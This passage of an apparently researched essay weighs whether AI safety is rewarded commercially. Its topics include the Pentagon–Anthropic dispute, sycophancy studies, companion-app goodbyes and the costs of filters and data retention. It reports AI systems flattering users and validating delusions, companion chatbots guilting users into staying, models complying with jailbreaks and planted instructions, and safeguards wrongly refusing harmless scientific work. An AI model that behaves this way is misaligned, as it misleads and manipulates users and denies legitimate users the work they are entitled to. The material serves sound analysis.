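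The contract nevertheless ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Fortune (2026) reported that it also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, and that the two sides had been arguing over the limits for months. According to PPC Land, Amodei said Anthropic already supported 98% to 99% of potential uses and objected only to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

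Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's demand to remove its AI guardrails. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* describes his threats to stop using the company's products and to penalise it under national security powers. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. DW (2026) reported that he publicly called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said AI was not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a human in charge. His first reason concerns the rights of people other than the customer, while the second is partly about quality, since an army also wants its weapons to hit the right target.

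Along with the supply-chain designation, Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a litigant's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how many customers disliked the safeguards, because the contractors were ordered to leave. Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the dispute.

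The two courts that reached opposite conclusions were ruling on different designations. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. The military, as the customer, saw the safeguard as a defect in the product. Hegseth argued that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail, and the appeals court's majority accepted that argument.

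On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

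### How consumers reacted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed, so users could compare two similar products whose makers had made opposite choices. Many reacted at once by deleting the ChatGPT app. US deletions on Saturday, 28 February were almost four times those of the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use. From then until 3 March, daily deletions averaged three times the rate of the previous 30 days.

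Tech Digest reported that downloads of Claude rose at the same time, by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday.

These percentages probably represent a small share of users. If one American user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, tripling that rate for four days would remove an extra eight in 1,000, or less than 1%. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience at 250.5 million people a day despite the backlash.

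By June, there was little sign of lasting change, and ChatGPT was still clearly ahead. In Zou's survey, 58% of American users relied mainly on ChatGPT, 25% on Gemini and 7% on Claude. She surveyed people only once, so her figures don't show how many of February's new Claude users stayed, and 7% might be well above Claude's earlier share.

Zou also asked about trust. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. Of those who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Among people who knew ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% placed it in their top three. Four months after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, people who didn't use Claude still trusted Anthropic less than people who didn't use ChatGPT trusted OpenAI. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who trust it may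 be more likely to try it.

The reaction counts as a revealed preference for ethics, and for a safeguard that mostly protects other people. But switching was easy. Both apps have free versions, so users who moved faced some inconvenience and lost their saved conversations, but didn't have to spend money. Some were probably protesting against the Trump administration, and others may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity because it was in the news. A better test would be whether people kept paying for the more principled product after a competitor became cheaper or better.

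### Moving to cheaper open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models come closer to that test because they are usually cheap. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes them as eroding the large American companies' commercial edge just as those companies warn about AI's risks.

The shift was already visible in 2025. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 1% of the service's weekly traffic in late 2024 and almost 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year. OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily, so the figures probably overstate how quickly other businesses moved. But they leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

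Low prices clearly attract buyers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it "fast and cheap". But in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Nagle and Yue found that closed models, which customers can use only through their makers or licensed providers, still had about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, despite costing six times as much as open models on average and performing only modestly better. Customers evidently cared about something besides price and test scores, which could include reliability, familiarity or trust.

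Buyers also have reasons to choose an open-weight model that have little to do with price. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. A company can adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can withdraw or suddenly change it. Some of these are safety benefits for the buyer.

Weak safeguards can also attract customers. More than half of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter was role-play and storytelling, where users often complain about refusals. These customers would rather not have some safeguards, and aren't ignoring them to save money. Many users similarly seem to enjoy flattery that does them no good.

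The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found large differences in safety between American models and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025). When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model they tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Complying with malicious requests mostly endangers other people, but an agent that follows planted instructions could cost customers their passwords or money.

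The evaluation came from a government that wants American companies to win, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. In the evaluation, one American model matched DeepSeek's best model across 13 performance tests at 35% lower cost on average. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task, so some customers who switched to save money may not have saved any.

It is harder to establish whether buyers weighed safety at all. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly tenfold or more in the months before the evaluation, but those buyers could not have seen its results. Some governments did react to safety concerns, but Australia and Taiwan, for example, banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025 to protect their own data. To isolate the effect of safety, researchers would need to compare demand for models of similar price and quality before and after a bad safety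 report. The existing usage figures don't allow that, and businesses mostly cite performance and cost when they explain their choices.

Customers may notice the cost of a safeguard more as model prices fall. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A filter that costs one cent per million tokens would have added 0.05% to the 2022 price but 14% to the 2024 price. But if the filter is itself an AI model, its cost should fall too.

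## Whether users reward products that are bad for them

A company can learn within seconds whether a user liked a chatbot's answer, but it may never learn whether the answer helped them. The difference matters most for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A man who asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding may enjoy reading that he was and click the thumbs-up button. A company that trains its next model on such clicks will probably get a chatbot that agrees with even more people.

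Flattery is a harder case for the view that safety sells than the lemons problem is. Better information could solve the lemons problem, but a user may recognise flattery and still prefer it.

### How approval enters a product

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses users' reactions to train its models. Engineers first train a model on examples of good responses, written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

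The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 4 and 8, respectively. If the user signal has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer totals 7 − 3*w* and the flattering one totals 5 + 3*w*. The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds one third, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

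OpenAI considers users' approval again when it decides whether to release the model. It runs prepared tests of ability and safety, and experienced staff chat with the model to see how it behaves. It then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The same bias can therefore favor a flattering model both in training and at release, because the A/B test relies on much the same ratings that distorted the training.

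### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

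The prepared tests mostly gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and the company's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

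OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few colleagues, and it released the update because users had liked it. The multitask model predicts roughly this outcome when a company can measure one goal much better than another.

The update had reached everyone by Friday, 25 April. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company responded by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

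This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, so the thumbs-up signal may have mattered less than the account suggests. Its description of the launch decision is easier to believe because it makes OpenAI look bad.

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of this version of ChatGPT gives some support to the view that markets punish bad products, but the version was conspicuously sycophantic. If OpenAI had made ChatGPT slightly more agreeable with each of ten updates, users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

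OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model rested only on judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days before, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities.

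### Sycophancy since the update

After one version was withdrawn, models from OpenAI and other companies were still quite sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models between March and August 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Other readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

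More recent models are still sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance had not changed significantly since 2024, so there is little sign of an industry-wide improvement after OpenAI's embarrassment. However, they measured only one form of sycophancy and used another AI model to count the arguments.

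Companies could apparently reduce sycophancy quite easily. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. With no special instructions, the model agreed with a user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where a neutral model would score about 50%. In another test, where a simulated user repeatedly argued against its answers, it finished with the right answer only 60% of the time. With instructions to put accuracy before agreement, that figure rose to 82%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. If written instructions can do this much, companies are partly choosing to leave the remaining sycophancy in place, perhaps because users like it.

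### How much agreement users want

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how sycophancy affects people and whether they like it. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI response that either supported or criticised their conduct. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

In both experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

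The same responses made participants less willing to resolve conflicts. After discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot, participants considered themselves 25% more in the right than those who had used the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 62% and 28%. One possible reason for these effects is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see whether anyone apologised.

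The comparison may also make sycophancy look more popular than it is. The critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would prefer a supportive adviser to that one, so a company can't infer from this preference how they would feel about an adviser who presented both sides.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% that random choice would produce.

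People who chose the less candid chatbot mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company could still find customers for a more candid chatbot among the 45% who did not choose it, but these results give the company no reason to make candour the default.

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a different conclusion about demand. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, what to forecast for the stock market, and how much to share with a stranger. Some discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot and others with one told to be more sycophantic, which raised the share of arguments on the user's side from 62% to 77%. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points).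 They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, although that difference could be due to chance. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised demand by more than five percentage points, so participants evidently cared more about having a better model than a more agreeable one.

The experiment also complicates the assumption that a sycophantic product is bad for its users overall. Participants who started out leaning in opposite directions made more similar decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot than participants who had no chatbot, and they made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Even one-sided advice seems to have contained useful information. Participants liked the more sycophantic version a little less, and they were right to, because it removed nearly all of the movement towards agreement.

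Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss three political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one that put accuracy first, and two instructed to be more sycophantic. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than the ordinary model on satisfaction and 0.52 points lower on trust. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model.

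These results fit together surprisingly well once the comparisons are side by side.

| Study | Less sycophantic chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Which users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to condemn the user's actions | Told to approve of them | More sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Told to affirm the user's views | More sycophantic |
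| Naveed and Fain | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary model | More sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Told to agree and validate | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | Told to be more sycophantic | Less sycophantic, slightly |

Users seem to prefer more sycophancy up to roughly the level of ordinary models, and to gain nothing from more beyond that. (The neutral chatbot in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues was less agreeable than an ordinary one because a second step removed validating language from its answers.) Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to users' "bliss point". That would be a natural result of years of training on users' ratings, and would explain why sycophancy has stopped increasing but has not fallen.

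If users prefer some sycophancy, a company could still make its chatbot somewhat more candid with little effect on its ratings, because a smooth curve is nearly flat at its highest point. Suppose sycophancy runs from 0 to 10, users like a level of 6 best, and their average rating is 4.4 − 0.02(*s* − 6)², where *s* is the level. Reducing sycophancy from 6 to 5 lowers the rating by only 0.02 points, while removing it altogether lowers the rating by 0.72. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can detect a difference of 0.02, and if it always releases the version with the higher rating, it will eventually return to 6.

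The bliss point remains a hypothesis. No single study here tried many levels of sycophancy on the same task, and someone choosing an investment may want less reassurance than someone who has just quarrelled with their mother. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that people may have rated the accurate version low more because of its manner than because it disagreed with them. If so, a company might keep users happy with a chatbot that disagrees warmly. The imagined quarrels offer a little support for this, since a friendlier style didn't affect whether people thought they were in the right.

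Users' reactions to sycophantic chatbots also vary widely around the average. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users found the chatbot's constant praise irritating and wrote instructions to stop it. Some tested the chatbot, for example by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object. But others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation and valued it as emotional support.

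Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing sycophancy entirely. Their evidence is forum posts, so it can't establish that the affirmation helped. It does suggest that a choice of personalities would please more users than any single default. However, the people who choose the most agreeable setting may include those it harms most.

### Ratings now and satisfaction later

OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight will work only if users eventually stop liking what is bad for them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found that this happens to some extent in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, through humour, displays of emotion and claims to have had experiences of its own. Relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy, since a warm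 chatbot can still disagree, but it raises the same question about early ratings. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to four points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the distant ones more so. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. A company that relied on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people wanted such a chatbot, and later ratings would correct most of the error.

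Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in future AI companionship, although their emotional and social health had not improved. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot causes this pattern in one additional person for every 23 who use it instead of a distant one. A company that measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back may count these people among its most satisfied customers.

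Sycophancy itself may be even harder to detect in ratings. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew. They also continued to find it more helpful, so three weeks of ratings would have given the company no sign of a problem.

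Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics on which users might be tempted to act unwisely. But users' ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed the difference, no matter how late they were collected. To find such effects, a company has to ask users about the rest of their lives, and it has little commercial reason to do that.

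Small average effects can also hide a few very serious ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed over dozens of messages that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases. In most of these conversations, the analysis measured potential rather than actual harm. But the users typically asked for the validation and built on it, so they are unlikely to complain to the company.

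### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They earn money mainly from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so their owners usually gain when people use them more. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

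Researchers sent 200 goodbye messages to each of six popular apps. On five of them, between 13.5% and 59% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. It was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, so the difference might be due to the company's legal form or to its business model.

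De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye to it. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

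| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
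| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they expected to enjoy it. Curiosity and anger explained more of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot. An app that counted minutes or messages would have recorded this as greater engagement.

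The right-hand column suggests that customers would punish some of the tactics. A company whose chatbot pretends to restrain users or begs them to stay might prolong a conversation briefly but later lose a subscriber. But hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say was by far the most effective tactic, and it made people no more likely to say they would quit. Lawsuits over harm to users might be a stronger deterrent in general, but participants thought a company that used the hint hardly more deserving of a lawsuit than a company that let people go.

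People who imagine quitting an app may behave differently when they use it. Losing a minute and a half once is trivial, but someone who hears the same hint every night may start to resent it or get used to going to bed later. The experiment was too short to tell which, and an owner who looked only at minutes and cancellations would have no reason to find out.

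## What safety costs in price, usefulness and time

A safeguard creates no conflict between ethics and profit if it adds no expense, takes no time and leaves the product just as useful. How strongly customers, managers and investors resist a safeguard depends largely on how much money, time and usefulness it takes away, which varies greatly from one safeguard to another.

### Running costs

Companies pay for the computing power that their safety filters use on every request. The simplest filter is a second AI model that checks everything the first one reads or writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

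Safety filters need much less computing than they did in 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 filters added 23.7% to computing, while their replacements add about 1%. Even if computing made up the whole price of the $30 coding job on Fable in the earlier example, the old filters would have added $7.11 and the new ones would add about 30 cents. A developer who runs thousands of jobs a day would notice the old charge but might not notice the new one.

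The savings come from using the expensive filter only on suspicious requests. While a model works on a request, it produces internal numbers called activations, which it normally discards. A probe is a tiny classifier that checks these numbers for signs of misuse. It costs very little because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. Anthropic's probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges for a more expensive check. As a share of the cost of answering, the two stages together add roughly

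*p* + *fc*,

where *p* is the cost of the probe, *f* is the share of requests that get the second check, and *c* is the cost of that check. If the probe costs almost nothing and the second check costs as much as the answer itself, checking 2% of requests adds about 2% to the bill. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model detected cyber misuse more accurately than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer filters, reports a hundredfold saving over running a small classifier on everything.

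The first stage can also afford to be overcautious, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public version of Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe from another developer, Reflection AI, slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. However, the probe ran on an additional chip. If the model needed eight such chips, a ninth would add 12.5% to the hardware, so the loss of speed understates the cost.

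All these figures come from companies that build the filters, and they cover only a few kinds of misuse, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. But they give less reason to worry that filters will become a large part of the total cost as models get cheaper, since a probe's cost should fall along with the model's.

Developing a filter is a fixed cost, which is easier for a large company to bear. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer system. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that would cost $340,000, or about 0.002% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The same testing would cost a start-up with annual revenue of $2 million 17% of its revenue for the year.

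### Refused requests

A filter that adds little to the computing bill can still make a product less useful by blocking legitimate work. Wrongful refusals fall mostly on customers whose work resembles misuse, so the average rate can be misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first filters, reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a general chemistry test but 26% in a much harder one. A professional chemist might therefore have found the filters intolerable, even though a student would rarely have noticed them. Larger filters mostly made fewer such mistakes, so a company could reduce wrongful refusals by spending more on computing.

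More recent models also differ widely. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three of Anthropic's Claude models responded to biological sequences for toxins and to harmless ones.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

At these rates, if a laboratory submitted 1,000 sequences, ten of them for toxins, Sonnet would refuse about eight of the toxins and 372 harmless sequences. Opus would refuse nearly as many toxins but only 65 harmless sequences, so most of Sonnet's refusals of harmless sequences would add very little protection. Haiku would be the most convenient for honest researchers, but it refused no toxins. The only sequence it flagged in the test was a harmless one, which it described as containing invalid codes.

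These rates come from one specialised task, and most customers never ask a chatbot about toxins. Still, they suggest that a company can sometimes make a safeguard much less disruptive without giving up much protection. It can also place fewer restrictions on specialists, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but it then has to verify who they are.

Customers complain about restrictions, especially hidden ones. Fortune (2026) covered a backlash in June over Fable 5 silently downgrading its service for some requests. Anthropic said the restrictions kept Claude from helping America's adversaries to optimise their own AI chips and did not affect "the vast majority of coding and ML work", but it changed course.

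When a model openly refuses a request, the customer can rephrase it or try another supplier. If the model secretly gives a weaker answer instead, the customer still pays full price and may blame the model or themselves. Hidden safeguards therefore create their own lemons problem, because customers can't judge the quality of what they are buying. However, complaints don't measure how many customers leave, and the evidence that customers will reject a product over a safeguard is stronger when privacy is involved.

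### Keeping customers' data

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A filter that checks each conversation separately may flag neither.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable future models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that little changed for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept for safety. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier doesn't store prompts or answers.

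Storage is a trivial part of the cost. A million tokens of English text are about four or five megabytes, which a cloud provider might store for roughly a hundredth of a cent a month. Sending that much text to Fable 5.1 cost $10.

Many customers objected to Anthropic having the data, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists several of their reasons. A business may have to tell all its customers about a new company that holds their data, and amend its contracts. Rules may also limit who can read legally privileged documents or drug safety reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that thieves can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero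 retention were unaffected because it had never had their data.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to the same comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic also discusses the problem in its prospectus and links it to its Fable models.

The effect on sales is hard to isolate. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites spending data from companies that use Ramp's payment cards. Fable 5 received 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, while Opus 4.8 received 28%. Willison thinks the figures support the idea that Fable's price limited its use. Some customers may have had both objections.

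Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic warned that its rule requiring data logs would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and within about a week it previewed a system meant to detect patterns of misuse across requests while showing its staff only a narrow safety signal, not the prompts.

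Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, less than three months after the rule took effect (CX Today, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. The system entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

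Competition changed how Anthropic protects against misuse, but the company did not abandon monitoring. If the new system works, most of the objections to retention will turn out to have been about how it was designed. When the two systems were first compared, neither company had explained how its software could read data that its employees supposedly could not see, and neither had published an independent audit.

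The compromise may also reduce protection. While the new system is being introduced, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this temporary option to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Filters still check requests immediately, but the company loses some of its ability to connect one request with another. Even under the new system, a warning to the customer is most useful when an outsider has stolen an employee's password, and less useful if the customer's own security team is involved in the misuse.

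### The price of a month

Delaying a model's release can cost far more than computing. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that holding back models could slow it relative to its rivals. It also says that model versions released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Mowshowitz puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion. Eighty per cent of that is about $13.4 billion, or $4.5 billion a month. The $17 billion in Anthropic's later filing gives the same monthly figure after rounding.

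If Anthropic had released all those versions a month later, it would have lost at most about $4.5 billion in sales during that month. It would have lost that much only if customers had bought nothing from it instead, but many could have kept using older models. In July, Ramp's customers still spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on the newer Sonnet 5.

OpenAI's experience suggests a smaller figure. Willison cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter to late August, to more than $40 billion, helped by the release of GPT-5.6 in July. That implies revenue of about $30 billion before the rise. Even if the new model caused the entire increase, it added only about 26% of the new total, since customers were already paying for older models. The same share of Anthropic's revenue would be about $1.5 billion a month, a third of the upper bound.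 This comparison is rough, but it at least allows for customers who would have used an older model.

Delaying one model should cost less still. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* says Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, mainly because of its cybersecurity abilities, and released Fable, a version with guardrails, two months later. According to the report Willison cites, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in July, or $5.4 billion a month. If Ramp's customers were typical, Fable's 8% share would have been worth about $430 million in its first full month on sale. A month's delay would have lost Anthropic less than that, because some of the money would have gone to Opus instead. But Fable's share might have been higher without the retention rule.

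These sums leave out revenue from customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return. That loss could exceed a month's revenue, although businesses that already use several suppliers can easily come back. If rivals also wait, customers have nowhere better to go, and much of the revenue is postponed rather than lost.

Companies sometimes accept delays for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some work on training new models because of safety concerns, while Anthropic said it saw no current need to do the same, according to Axios. The pause might put OpenAI behind its competitors, but it doesn't immediately take a product off the market.

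A company can also reduce the cost of delay by testing earlier or by releasing a restricted version first, such as the telephone assistant that calls only businesses' listed numbers. With a restricted version, it would lose revenue only from customers who needed the missing features.

### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work makes the product better. In 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions and produce less harmful text. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT models' answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For the largest version, the additional training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Scores on some standard language tests fell, which the researchers called an "alignment tax", but they removed most of the loss by changing the training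 method.

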